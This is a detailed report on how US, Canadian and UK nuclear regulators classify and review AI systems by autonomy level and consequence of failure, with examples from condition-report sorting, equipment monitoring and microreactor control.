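None of the five preferred documents would bind licensees. That is sensible at an early stage, since a regulation takes years to write and might set thresholds for systems that nobody ends up building. But Task 1.5 had left open new regulations on autonomous operation, and the group put rulemaking among the options it liked least. Without new regulations, any extra scrutiny at NRC Level 3 or 4 would come from guidance and reviewers' judgement under the existing rules.

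The group recommended that each subject area pick the kind of document that suited it, because a desk guide might help inspectors but would not help anyone develop a cybersecurity plan. The NRC would begin with topics where AI was going to affect regulated work, such as online monitoring or cybersecurity, and other areas could learn from the results. Dennis did not mention the five levels or Task 1.5 in his slides.

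Organising guidance by subject allows people who know what happens when a pump fails to write the guidance on pump monitoring. A general scale of autonomy does not include that knowledge. However, different subject areas might treat the same degree of autonomy differently, with one requiring a person to approve every action and another requiring only that a person watch. A common scale could prevent this if each level came with requirements.

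### How the NRC grades equipment monitoring

Condition monitoring means using sensor data to judge the state of equipment, as the pump-vibration model does. Argonne and Sandia national laboratories and NRC staff evaluated machine learning for this purpose in a "tabletop" project, which is a paper exercise. According to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, a web page with the agendas of its AI meetings, the three presented a review of the draft report in March 2026. Dennis had said that a research information letter on the project would give evaluation options for a variety of uses.

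The NRC has also worked out how to grade its scrutiny of condition monitoring. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, described a "risk-informed graded approach", which the agency had explored in a report that February. Four factors help decide how closely to examine a monitoring system:

- how much the equipment matters to risk, in four classes under section 50.69 of the regulations;
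- whether the system describes the equipment's condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts one;
- how significant a failure of the system would be, including an incorrect action;
- whether the technology is proven or novel.

A trained model that predicts bearing failure in a cooling pump would rank fairly high under this approach, because the model is predictive and probably novel, and the pump is important. A fixed vibration alarm on the same pump would rank lower, because it only reports the present condition and plants have used alarms for decades. The approach therefore ranks the two systems differently without considering who makes the decisions.

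Autonomy is not one of the four factors. It could affect the third, since a wrong forecast is more serious when the model acts on it directly and no engineer can stop it, but a reviewer would have to make that connection. Leaving autonomy out matters little for systems that only advise, because a person always decides and the systems differ mainly in the harm that bad advice could do. But for the pump model at NRC Level 3, the omission could hide the most important change.

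Iyengar listed "levels of autonomy", along with reliability and explainability, under current work on another possible framework. It would be used to evaluate machine learning that helps monitor passive components, which are parts such as pipes and vessels that work without moving. He did not specify which levels the staff were using. If the work succeeds, autonomy may become one of several considerations in a specialised area, a much smaller role than it had in Task 1.5.

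The agency is also looking at monitoring as a replacement for scheduled tests, the area in which the Southwest Research Institute found the most guides with potential gaps. The traditional tests follow detailed instructions at set intervals. Staff are investigating methods that could offer an alternative to quarterly tests of check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction, and are developing criteria for evaluating these methods. Such criteria could give a company a definite standard to meet, but they would not cover when a model may act on the condition it detects.

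### The September 2026 workshop

In September 2023 the NRC held a workshop on the characteristics of AI that might affect regulation "at each level", using the table of levels as the starting point. The emphasis was different three years later, when the NRC (2026) announced its seventh AI workshop for 15 September. The agenda included updates on the agency's "AI maturity and regulatory readiness", demonstrations of AI that its own staff used, and discussions of innovation in the industry. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, was to open the meeting.

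The NRC also said in advance that the event would include an update on AI research and regulatory considerations, but it did not mention levels of autonomy. In October, a one-sentence summary on the agency's AI page described the day as a discussion of internal uses and of progress on regulatory and technical considerations. The summary contains no new guidance and no requirement for any level, and it is too short to show whether individual speakers discussed the levels.

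### Whether unclear rules deter applications

James Slider of the Nuclear Energy Institute warned the NRC in 2022 that, without clear guidance, companies were unlikely to attempt AI uses that needed its review. Lamb reported that at the September 2024 workshop, the institute argued for a flexible framework that would encourage innovation while ensuring safety and transparency. Other industry participants asked the NRC to consider "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies and the regulator would work together on how to use AI in safety-related applications.

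These requests are compatible with Slider's complaint, because a company can want to know what evidence will satisfy a reviewer without wanting a detailed regulation that rules out its design. The two goals are in some tension, though, because it is harder to predict how a reviewer will apply a more flexible framework.

NRC staff say they can already review AI. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (Nextgov, February 2025) reported that, according to Dennis's account of the gap assessment, the agency could probably extend its current policies to many new uses. The NRC was still looking at more concise requirements. In September 2025, Dennis added that meeting before an application and sharing draft documents had been helpful. The agency's earlier evaluations of machine learning could also inform its reviews of newer systems.

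The staff are probably right that they can review an application, and the gap assessment supports them. But Slider's concern was whether a company could know what to expect. Dennis largely conceded this problem, acknowledging that without guidance it is "difficult for both applicant and evaluator to assess completeness". Both may be unsure when the company has submitted enough, and for the pump model, each extra request from the reviewer could mean months of further testing.

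The evidence that this uncertainty has kept applications away is weaker. Hall and Bales (2025), in *NRC and Artificial Intelligence*, told state officials in June 2025 that many of the industry's uses of AI were in activities the NRC does not regulate, with regulated uses "coming soon". Companies might have started with unregulated uses because they feared an unpredictable review, or because they wanted to learn on low-risk systems first, as the Nuclear Energy Institute had said they did. Lamb's account of the 2024 workshop mentions no company that gave up an application for lack of guidance.

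The NRC and companies risk waiting for each other. The working group judged its options for guidance partly by the uses of AI it already knew about, while companies may hold back more ambitious uses until guidance exists. The staff had tried to avoid this with Task 1.4, under which the NRC would ask companies about their planned AI applications and budget for the reviews, but they foresaw that accurate answers might be hard to get. The proposals for a pilot programme or a sandbox are more promising because either would give both sides a real system to work on before they committed themselves.

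Meetings before an application help only companies that intend to apply. Engineers who decide for themselves under section 50.59 would have no such meeting, and without guidance on autonomy they could overlook a risk that an NRC reviewer would have caught.

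## The 2024 chart that added the consequences of failure

In September 2024 the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published a chart that sorts AI systems along two axes. One axis shows how much an AI does without people, as the table in the 2023 plan does. The other shows how serious a failure of the AI would be.

The three agencies had agreed in March 2022 to share what they knew about new technologies. According to *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (Churchill, 2024), they set up a working group on AI that November, with one member from each agency. The NRC's member was Matt Dennis, who helped write the 2023 plan. The group's paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), is mostly about engineering principles, human factors and the upkeep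 of AI systems. The chart takes up three of its pages.

The autonomy axis uses the names of the NRC's levels but merges them into two halves. With the axis for failure, this gives four regions:

| | Insight and collaboration (NRC Levels 1 and 2) | Operation and full autonomy (NRC Levels 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three | Region four |
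| Failure would have little or no effect on them | Region one | Region two |

### The four regions

In region one, the AI informs a person and its mistakes matter little. The forecast for ordering spare pump bearings would fit here. The regulators suggest companies may have more flexibility with such systems, but still recommend designing the software to tolerate faults and verifying that it works.

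In region two, the AI makes the decisions, but a failure would do little harm, as with an AI that runs the heating in a plant's office building. The regulators' main concern is upkeep. The company has to maintain the AI so that its performance does not decline, and follow a preset procedure for changing it and notifying others. People may also have less time to step in when something goes wrong.

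Region three covers AI that helps people design or maintain safety systems. Someone can check the output before using it, but an undetected error could be serious, so the regulators want a "robust verification process" for every output. They also warn of common-cause failure, in which one fault affects several systems at once. If a company uses the same tool at several reactors, the tool could make the same mistake at all of them.

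The example for region four is AI-optimised control and protection algorithms. People may be unable to check these in time, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it fails. The second option is more realistic at present because, as the regulators acknowledge, most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. They suggest using conventional equipment to limit what the AI can do. For a model that switches two cooling pumps, a simple interlock could block any command that would leave both off. They add that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that a company would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

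Some of these systems have no standard that covers them. The regulators give the example of an AI that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. They would expect the company to start from existing standards for control rooms, software safety and equipment classification, work out where these do not fit the AI, and find other ways to manage the remaining risk.

### Time to check an output

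Regions three and four differ in whether a person can check the output before it takes effect. The regulators accept that a human check may be technically possible in region four, but not necessarily "within a reasonable time limit", which they do not define.

Suppose the pump model wrongly recommends skipping an inspection. An engineer may have a week to study the vibration readings and find the mistake. If the same mistake leads the model to switch pumps while the plant urgently needs cooling, an equally skilled operator may have only seconds to find it.

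Time is a useful criterion because it shows whether a human check is realistic, but it can conflict with the autonomy axis. An AI that advises operators after a loss of cooling is on the collaboration side because people decide what to do. But if they have two minutes and cannot repeat the analysis, the time criterion puts it in region four. Conversely, a model might rewrite next year's maintenance schedule for the safety pumps without asking anyone, and engineers would still have months to correct it.

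The paper does not explain which criterion should take priority in such cases. Time is probably the better guide, because a person who nominally decides but cannot check the advice in time provides little protection.

People can miss an error even when they have plenty of time to find it. The ONR commissioned two reports on AI from Adelard, a London safety consultancy. One of them, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), asks whether operators will have the experience and knowledge, as well as the time, to recognise incorrect information. They may lack these if a company bought the AI to speed up work or to employ less skilled staff.

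The companion report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), also considers whether a failure is detectable, which the chart does not. Some wrong outputs are plausible enough to go unnoticed until they affect other parts of the plant. If an AI's failure would significantly affect safety functions, Adelard rates the AI as medium risk when its failures are detectable and high risk when they are not. A design tool in region three could therefore be riskier than its position on the chart suggests if its mistakes resemble good designs.

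### A maintenance tool that causes reactor trips

The regulators' most detailed example is an AI that analyses maintenance data from a reactor's turbine plant and determines whether the company can cut some of the maintenance. The turbine generates electricity and does not protect the reactor, so a mistake would seem to cost only money.

But too little maintenance could cause more unnecessary turbine trips, or sudden shutdowns. Some of these would trip the reactor too, because the turbine would no longer be taking the reactor's steam. Each reactor trip places a demand on the safety systems, and a basic principle of nuclear safety is to avoid unnecessary demands on them.

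Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor trips once every two years and its protection system fails once in 100,000 demands. On average, a trip with failed protection would occur once in 200,000 years. If poor turbine maintenance raises the rate to two trips a year, that becomes once in 50,000 years. The risk is four times as high, although the AI has no role in the protection system, which is as reliable as before.

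An engineer who checked the recommendations one at a time might approve them all, since skipping any single task could be reasonable. The harm would appear only in the number of trips over several years. To catch it, the company would have to monitor the trip rate as well as the AI's outputs.

The regulators discuss this tool under regions one and two but don't choose between them. It belongs in region one if an engineer approves each cut, and in region two if the tool changes the schedule by itself. Either way, the example shows that a system's place on the failure axis depends on how far the analysis follows the consequences, since a company that stopped its analysis at the turbine would see no safety problem.

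Adelard similarly argues that AI outside the safety systems can put stress on operators and other equipment if it fails often or raises many false alarms. A company that claims its AI has no effect on safety functions should therefore have to show that it does not interfere with them.

### Comparison with the five levels

The 2024 chart fixes the main flaw of the NRC's single scale, which mixes autonomy with the possibility of harm. Autonomous AI that does unimportant work now belongs in region two. A model that runs a minor valve by itself can go there if its effect on safety is slight. An AI that gives advice during an accident goes in the upper half. The regulators also link greater scrutiny to how significant a failure would be, whereas the 2023 plan linked it to a lack of human involvement.

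The failure axis is also less strict about small effects. The NRC's table puts any AI that "could" affect safety at NRC Level 2 or higher, which would arguably include the turbine tool. In the chart, an AI with a minimal effect stays in the lower half. But the regulators do not define "minimal" or "significant", and the chart has no category for a moderate effect, so companies and reviewers could still disagree.

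Merging NRC Levels 1 and 2 loses little, because they differed mainly in whether the AI could affect safety, which the chart shows on its other axis. Merging NRC Levels 3 and 4 loses more. If the pump model switches pumps while an operator watches, it is in region four, and it stays there if the company removes the operator, even though nobody can then reverse a bad decision.

Elsewhere in the paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC treat this difference as important and advise companies to consider whether people can intervene, how the AI hands over control, and when a person can give control back. How much protection a supervisor provides is a separate question, and the system's position on the chart does not give a company enough information to raise it.

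Adelard divides autonomy into four levels again: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. An AI with limited control makes simple decisions, such as moving one actuator, and an operator can overrule it. A fully autonomous AI plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems, probably with little oversight. These levels restore most of the distinction that the chart removed. Unlike the NRC's levels, they also depend on how much equipment an AI controls. The pump model would have limited control if it only chose between two pumps, but could be fully autonomous if it ran the whole cooling system.

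### Missing probabilities and benefits

Pierre-Daniel Bourgeau, a lawyer at the CNSC, has called the chart a "risk matrix" or "heat map", according to a webinar transcript on the law firm Gowling WLG's web page *Ahab Abdel-Aziz*. "Risk matrix" is slightly misleading, because a risk matrix usually compares how bad an event would be with how likely it is, and this chart has autonomy in place of likelihood.

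The regulators say that the chart is only one way to consider risk and does not show how to quantify it. It could hardly do so, because by their account no method exists for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. Autonomy is at best a rough substitute for that probability, since it gives some idea of how easily an error could get past people but not of how often the AI makes errors. Two pump models with the same job would have the same position on the chart even if one was wrong ten times as often. Adelard leaves the frequency of failure out of its risk table for the same reason, and notes that the frequency may change when a company retrains the model.

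The chart also omits the benefits of using AI. The regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed container in which workers handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. They suggest that the risk of an AI damaging the container could be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers would avoid if the AI took over the work. A company would have to make that comparison separately.

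The chart also has no legal force, so a company cannot avoid a review by arguing that its system is in region one. A disclaimer at the front of the paper states that it does not represent requirements or guidance from any of the three agencies, and CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*, a web page announcing the paper, repeats this. If one regulator accepts an AI system, the others may still want to assess it themselves.

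### A different definition of autonomy

The paper refers readers to the NRC's 2023 plan for the meaning of the levels, but it defines autonomy much as Dennis's September 2023 workshop slides do, by whether a system can handle situations nobody anticipated. The plan's definition depends on training.

The 2023 definition depends on where a system's behaviour comes from, so a reviewer can apply it by finding out how the company developed the system. It is harder to apply the newer definition, which depends on what the system can do, because nobody can list every unanticipated situation to test. With the newer definition, the regulators also accept that a system might be autonomous without AI, which the 2023 definition rules out by requiring training.

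The chart's autonomy axis measures human involvement, so it follows neither definition. For example, a trained algorithm might keep steam pressure steady without supervision, but only under conditions its designers had foreseen. It would be on the autonomous side of the chart, although it would not meet the paper's own definition of autonomy.

### Use of the chart since 2024

NRC staff have presented the chart but do not appear to have based any reviews on it. *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness* (Dennis 2025), presented at a National Academies symposium in March 2025, listed it first among the paper's contents, as did Hall and Bales's presentation to state officials in June. Both presentations described the paper's principles as a stopgap while agreed standards were lacking. Dennis did not include the chart in his slides when he presented the options for NRC guidance on AI that September.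 The agency's 2026 approach to grading equipment monitoring considers how significant a failure would be, as the chart does, but leaves out autonomy.

In Canada, Bourgeau went through all four regions in the webinar, about a year after the paper came out. He went further than the paper, saying that the higher regions require "stricter evaluation and control". He also announced that the three regulators' next papers would apply the chart to specific uses, such as predictive maintenance. That would be a good test, because the turbine example shows that a maintenance tool can be hard to place. But the NRC page on international work, dated November 2026, lists no such paper. It describes a newer project with France and Germany, which builds on the 2024 principles but concerns software that helps regulators analyse text, such as reports of events at plants.

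The most substantial later work was done in Britain by Adelard, a contractor for the ONR. Adelard based its risk model partly on the chart and made sure that systems could still be matched to the four regions, in case the ONR wanted to use them to grade its requirements. But it cautioned that discrete levels are unsuitable for describing how hard it is to show that an AI is safe, because this depends on how well people can understand and test the particular AI, and methods for doing so may improve. A small decision tree and a large neural network could both be region-four systems that control a pump, but the decision tree is easier to check because an engineer can read every rule in it. The ONR is free to ignore Adelard's recommendations.

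## AI advice at operating plants: Levels 1 and 2

US nuclear plants already use AI that advises people, which puts it at NRC Level 1 or 2. The two levels differ in whether the AI could affect safety, security or control. That is hard to judge for many tools because they do office work that concerns safety equipment.

### Software that sorts condition reports

In a plant's corrective action programme, workers write condition reports when they notice problems such as a leak, an odd noise or a missed step in a procedure. Staff then screen each report to decide how serious the problem is and who should deal with it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, describes this manual screening as a heavy burden.

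The most detailed account of AI in this work comes from Constellation, the power company that split from Exelon in 2022. Gene Kelly, a senior manager there, described its software at a conference session that March, and the transcript is in the NRC's *Am I a Robot?* (2022). He said each site generates 5,000 to 6,000 condition reports a year, or about 15 a day. *Using Machine Learning to Mitigate Risk in Nuclear Power Plants*, a page by Jensen Hughes, a consultancy that worked on the project, gives 10,000 to 20,000 per plant. Plants may differ in what they record, and a consultancy that offers this kind of software has a reason to quote a large number.

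Almost 99 percent of Constellation's reports were about issues of low significance. Based on Kelly's figures, that leaves about 60 reports of more serious issues per site each year, which the screeners must not miss.

Exelon had started the project before the split. Its slides for the NRC workshops of 2021 list some of the data in each report, including the site, the date and a code for the plant system. The software also reads the worker's own words. According to other slides from the same workshop series, the company hoped to process reports more consistently, find hidden trends and collect data automatically for NRC inspections. The government's Idaho National Laboratory, which collaborated on the work, has its own tool for analysing condition reports, called MIRACLE. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* counts it among more than a dozen AI applications at the laboratory.

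Constellation's first tool helps identify "functional failures", in which equipment could not do a job covered by an NRC regulation known as the maintenance rule. Companies must identify these failures because the rule requires them to monitor whether their maintenance is effective. The software flags reports that may describe a functional failure, and a person then decides whether one occurred. The screen shows the software's confidence and a short comment explaining the flag. Engineers responsible for each plant system also follow the daily reports on their equipment, so they may notice a failure that the software missed.

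Kelly said that the tool's "misrate" had been zero for two years. The developers had biased it towards catching failures of the equipment most important to safety, which is sensible because a missed failure could do far more harm than a false alarm, which wastes a few minutes. But he did not say how many real failures the tool had processed, and a clean record means little without that number. If there had been 120, a tool that misses one failure in 40 would still have had about a 5 percent chance of catching them all. The rate also includes only the misses that somebody noticed.

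### How a wrongly sorted report could affect safety

Software that sorts condition reports does not operate equipment, so a sorting error can do harm only after several other steps. For example, a technician might report a faint grinding noise from a cooling pump. The software rates the report as minor, planners schedule the repair for the next quarter, and the bearing fails before then, when the plant needs the pump. An operator or a scheduled test might find the fault first, but the wrong rating removes one chance to catch it.

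Errors can also hide a pattern. Three reports about three pumps may each look trivial but together point to a bad batch of bearings. A person who reads all three might notice the pattern. Software that looks for trends might notice it more reliably than a busy person, which is one of the better arguments for using it. But if the software rates reports one at a time and nobody reads the minor ones, the pattern may stay hidden until two pumps fail together.

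Kelly hoped that the software would preserve the knowledge of retiring employees. This could help new staff, but the engineers who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes need much of the same knowledge. He also stressed that people must keep validating its predictions, because procedures, rules and the plant itself change.

### The level of the sorting software

Constellation's tool fits NRC Level 2 for the reports it flags, because the software recommends a review and a person vets the recommendation and decides. A corrective action programme is meant to find problems before they become dangerous, and the developers tuned the tool to the equipment that matters most to safety. A company would therefore have a weak argument for NRC Level 1 if it claimed that the work is clerical and that an error would cause harm only through a long chain of events.

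The reports that the software does not flag are harder to classify, because there is no recommendation for anyone to vet. This case is close to NRC Level 3, since the software in effect decides that these reports need no special review, and the engineers who follow the daily reports act as supervisors who can step in.

How close depends on how carefully the engineers read the reports. If they read every report as thoroughly as before, the software only adds a check and saves little time. Kelly wanted it to eliminate "low-value work" and let people concentrate on important conditions, and most of the possible time saving is in the 99 percent of reports that matter least. A plant that saves more time is therefore likely to have people check those reports less. NRC Level 2 is still the best single label for the tool Kelly described, because the tool handled one narrow question and engineers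 followed the reports independently.

If the software closed minor reports by itself and an engineer looked through the closures each day, it would move up to NRC Level 3, or to NRC Level 4 if nobody looked. The company could make this change with one setting, without changing the model.

Under section 50.59, the rule on plant changes, a licensee would probably not need NRC approval for the tool at any of these levels. Sorting software does not alter the equipment or the accident analyses in the safety report, so the licensee's engineers would most likely screen it out at the first step. Section 50.54(a) is more relevant. It requires NRC approval for changes that reduce the licensee's commitments in its quality assurance programme, which includes corrective action. Automatic closure might break a commitment to have qualified staff review each report, but a licensee with more general commitments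 could probably go ahead.

The NRC would then depend on inspection. Under its inspection procedure *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), inspectors follow up four to eight selected issues at a plant each year and review trends twice. Every two years, a team also inspects the plant, with a budget of about 250 hours. These inspections cover the corrective action programme whether people or software do the sorting, and an inspector could ask why a serious problem had received a low rating. But eight issues are a tiny share of 5,000 reports. If the company also uses AI to gather material for the inspectors, as Exelon proposed, one sorting error could hide a problem from both the plant's staff and the NRC.

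Hall and Bales listed corrective action among the industry uses of AI that the NRC was preparing for in June 2025. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public NRC inspection finding or licensing decision about AI that sorts condition reports.

### Document-search assistants

Document-search assistants, such as the one at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, are an easier case. Staff ask for a procedure or an old design record, and the software finds it. Atomic Canyon, which makes such software, developed its search models using the vocabulary in more than 53 million pages of NRC records, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear licensing turns to AI*. An assistant that only locates documents for someone to read belongs at NRC Level 1, and its section 50.59 review would almost certainly end at the screening step.

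It may not stay at that level if people start to rely on its answers. An engineer who asks for the torque limit on a valve bolt and uses the number without opening the source is acting on a recommendation, and a wrong number could damage the valve. EPRI is testing an assistant for the whole industry. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists decision support and safety compliance among its goals, as well as finding information. Austin's slides include a warning that the output in the screenshots is unverified.

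Companies have also begun to apply AI to section 50.59 itself. Bradley Fox of NuclearN gave a talk on that subject at the NRC workshop in September 2025. An assistant that drafts the screening of a plant change is at NRC Level 2. It does not control plant equipment, but a persuasive error in its draft could lead engineers to make a change that the NRC should have reviewed first.

### The tabletop study of condition monitoring

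The second main use is condition monitoring. Argonne, Sandia and the NRC studied it in a tabletop exercise, in which they prepared and reviewed a mock application. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) presented the exercise in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* at the September 2025 workshop. Argonne supplied the AI and its safety case, and Sandia supplied the evaluation method.

Vilim and colleagues chose a test facility at Argonne called METL, which circulates liquid sodium, the coolant in some advanced reactor designs, but has no reactor. The AI monitored the system that purifies the sodium. This system includes a cold trap, a cooled vessel where impurities solidify instead of circulating. If the trap stops working, impurities can corrode metal or block narrow passages. They called the purification system "safety significant".

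The software, PRO-AID, relies on physics more than most AI does. Its developers give it equations for how the system should behave and adjust them to fit training data. They also estimate the uncertainty in the sensors and the model. In use, PRO-AID compares each reading with the value the equations predict and treats a mismatch as a symptom. It then ranks the possible causes by combining the symptoms with prior probabilities, which represent how common each fault is.

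In an example with invented numbers, several readings around the cold trap differ from the model's predictions, and the cause is either a blocked trap or a faulty sensor. Sensor faults are four times as common as blocked traps, so the prior probabilities are 80 percent for the sensor and 20 percent for the trap. A blocked trap would produce this pattern of readings 60 percent of the time, and a faulty sensor 5 percent of the time. Multiplying each prior by the matching percentage gives 0.12 for the trap and 0.04 for the sensor. The trap accounts for 0.12 of the 0.16 total, so the probability that it is blocked is 75 percent.

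If sensor faults were 19 times as common as trap faults, the priors would be 95 and 5 percent. The same readings would then give only a 39 percent probability that the trap was at fault, and a technician might replace a working sensor while the trap went on clogging. The choice of priors can therefore reverse the advice even though the readings and the physics are the same.

### How the reviewers judged the mock application

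In the first of the evaluation's two steps, reviewers checked whether the safety analysis report was complete enough to review. They used a four-grade scale in each of five areas: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For transparency, the lowest grade means that the AI is a "black box", and the highest means that users have an accurate mental model of how it works. Vilim and colleagues call the grades Levels 1 to 4, but these levels are unrelated to the NRC's levels of autonomy. They measure how well the developer has established that the AI can be trusted.

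In the second step, the reviewers asked how each of the five areas affected the safety of the whole system. Vilim and colleagues pointed out that the best-performing model might not produce the safest system. For example, a slightly less accurate model could be the better choice if engineers understood its warnings and knew when to doubt them.

The reviewers then asked for more information, as the NRC does with real applications. Of the 12 typical questions that Vilim and colleagues list, seven concern the tool's use after installation:

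- what performance the tool must achieve before a plant may use it
- how to check that its estimates of uncertainty are right
- where to set the threshold for detecting a fault
- how to set the prior probabilities
- how to decide when it needs recalibration
- how it fits into the plant's maintenance procedures
- by what logic it decides that a sensor is faulty

The other five are about how the developers divided and tested their data, how they verified the physics, how accuracy varies with each input, and what happens when a faulty sensor is removed.

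The main lesson was that developers should think about deployment while they are still doing the research, and that reviewers should look closely at deployment. Vilim and colleagues also suggested using the five-area scale as a checklist before an application is submitted, which would partly address the industry's complaint that companies do not know what reviewers expect. They left the hardest number, how accurate the AI has to be, for future work. They thought it should depend on how the AI affects the system's safety. They did not give a verdict on the mock application or an error rate for PRO-AID.

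The exercise was probably easier than many real reviews would be. Argonne's own researchers had developed PRO-AID and could answer questions about it, whereas a power company that buys a monitoring tool may not know how the vendor trained it. Reviewers can also check PRO-AID's equations, but they would have much less to check in a large neural network. The mock application began with a submission, so it did not address whether the NRC would see the tool at all.

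### Later results from the tabletop study

Vilim and colleagues expected to publish a full report in early 2026. They had a draft by March, but the final version does not appear to have come out by December.

PRO-AID now has a language model that explains its diagnoses and answers operators' questions. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that the developers added a separate engine to limit the explanations to the plant's data and models, and that the software diagnosed a faulty sensor at METL. Clear explanations would help an engineer vet the advice, but they might also make wrong advice more convincing. The reviewers' usability area covers this danger under "too much trust in AI".

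*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, May 2026) again used METL and PRO-AID as an example, in a project on AI agents that would handle exchanges between applicants and the NRC. Dave, a member of Argonne's tabletop team, estimated that such agents could shorten nuclear reviews by 65 percent. This estimate concerns paperwork and is not evidence of how well PRO-AID finds faults.

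An international exercise on AI for real-time monitoring supports the tabletop's broad approach. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants saw considerable value in such tools but found them hard to justify technically. They did not think explainable AI was enough where the consequences for safety were higher. A May 2025 NRC report on digital monitoring likewise calls for rigorous validation of the uncertainties in both sensor data and predictions.

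### When monitoring advice needs NRC approval

If a plant used PRO-AID as in the tabletop study, with engineers deciding what to do about each diagnosis, it would be at NRC Level 2. The same type of software could be at Level 1 on less important equipment. At the May 2026 meeting where Iyengar spoke, Giancarlo Lenci of Metroscope, a company that sells diagnostic software, gave an example of such software moving to more important equipment. Metroscope's main business is finding faults in the steam cycle, which reduce a plant's electricity output. Missing one usually costs the plant money, although it could also trip the reactor. Metroscope has now demonstrated its diagnostics on the system that cleans the reactor water at a US plant, and it describes its newer work as covering "safety-related auxiliary systems".

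Monitoring that only adds information would often pass a section 50.59 screening without going to the NRC. The answer may change when a company wants to use the results to test equipment less often, and it depends on where the test interval is written down:

- If the interval is only in the company's own maintenance schedule, the company can usually change it after its own evaluation.
- If it is in the technical specifications, the company needs a licence amendment, unless its licence already includes an approved programme for adjusting such intervals.
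- If it comes from the engineering code for testing pumps and valves that NRC regulations make mandatory, the company needs the NRC to authorise an alternative.

A monitoring tool at NRC Level 2 could therefore need approval even though an engineer makes every decision, while a tool that reschedules optional inspections by itself might not. A tool that lengthened intervals on its own would be at NRC Level 3 if engineers supervised it and at NRC Level 4 if they did not. For a required test, the company would presumably need advance approval of the tool's method and limits, since it could not apply to the NRC each time the tool changed a date.

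Companies are interested in the third kind of interval. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined for the NRC how advanced monitoring, including machine learning, could meet the testing requirements for safety-related equipment. TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, intends to use continuous monitoring to meet a newer version of the testing code. TerraPower's chief plant engineer says in the NRC's summary of the May meeting, *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), that maintenance engineers would use the data to decide when to do the work. That is NRC Level 2 if the monitoring uses AI. TerraPower also hopes to monitor nine units from one place eventually. Engineers following the valves at all nine might check only those the software picked out and leave the rest unread, as with the unflagged condition reports.

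Meeting participants also discussed the NRC's authority over monitoring of equipment that is not safety-related. The staff replied that they were preparing for applications that use monitoring to satisfy regulatory requirements, especially for testing. This focus excludes most tools at NRC Level 1, which is reasonable as long as companies classify the tools correctly.

As of December 2026, the NRC does not appear to have publicly approved or rejected a modern AI monitoring tool at an operating plant. Its page on AI in the industry, updated on 5 November, mentions no such decision. Dennis has cited two NRC evaluations of machine learning, but both are much older than the autonomy levels.

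The closest recent decisions concern data validation and reconciliation, a technique that checks plant measurements against one another and against physical laws to estimate a reactor's true power. Lenci said the NRC approved power increases based on it in 2024. Plants analyse their safety at 102 percent of licensed power to allow for measurement error, and a more accurate estimate lets them use part of that margin to generate electricity. The technique needs no trained model, so it would normally be at NRC Level 0. The NRC still had to review it because the companies wanted to change the power limit in their licences.

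## AI control of a reactor: Levels 3 and 4

The AI tools at operating plants mostly advise people. At NRC Levels 3 and 4, an algorithm would change a reactor's power or cooling by itself, and a person would at most supervise. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) found that nuclear plants used AI only for work that was not safety-related, so this kind of control was a distant prospect at the time.

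Microreactors are the most likely candidates for AI control. These small reactors typically produce a few megawatts, compared with about 1,000 for a large plant, and companies hope to build them in factories and ship them to mines, military bases and data centres. The NRC seems to have intended Task 1.5, its planned framework for autonomous operation, mainly for new designs. For example, the owner of a 5-megawatt microreactor that powers a remote mine might want software to run it with nobody on site.

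### The control loop

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, uses the term "control loop" for all the functions that directly influence a plant's state in real time. Andreas Bye works at IFE, a Norwegian research institute, on an international project about people and technology in control rooms. His loop includes the human operators. At the mine, software would take over most of their part in it:

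1. Sensing: detectors count neutrons, which shows the reactor's power, and thermometers measure the coolant. Another signal shows how much electricity the mine needs.
2. Diagnosis: the software works out what the readings mean. If the coolant is getting colder, the mine may be drawing more heat, or a thermometer may be faulty.
3. Choice of action: the software raises the power in the first case and ignores the thermometer in the second.
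4. Actuation: motors move the control rods. The readings change, and the loop starts again.

The reactor protection system stays outside this software, with its own sensors and fixed limits.

A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous inside this loop than in an advisory tool. If the software relies on a thermometer that wrongly reads cold, it raises the power. The coolant gets hotter, but the thermometer still reads cold, so the software raises the power again. An engineer who received the same diagnosis as advice could compare it with other readings before acting.

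An AI can also take over only one step. Muhlheim and colleagues describe a system that reads a plant's instruments and predicts the type of disturbance under way. The system is at NRC Level 2 if an operator then decides what to do, and at Level 3 or 4 if the prediction triggers the action without a human decision.

Parts of the loop have been automatic for decades. Bye's example is a controller that keeps the liquid in a tank at a set level. The usual kind, a PID controller, calculates how far to open a valve from three terms:

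valve opening = P × error + I × error added up over time + D × rate of change of the error

The error is the gap between the level engineers want and the level in the tank. If they want 2 metres and the tank holds 1.8, the error is 0.2 metres, and the first term opens the valve in proportion to it. The second term opens the valve further if the error persists, perhaps because of a leak. The third starts closing it as the error shrinks, so the level does not overshoot. Engineers choose the fixed numbers P, I and D, so this is NRC Level 0.

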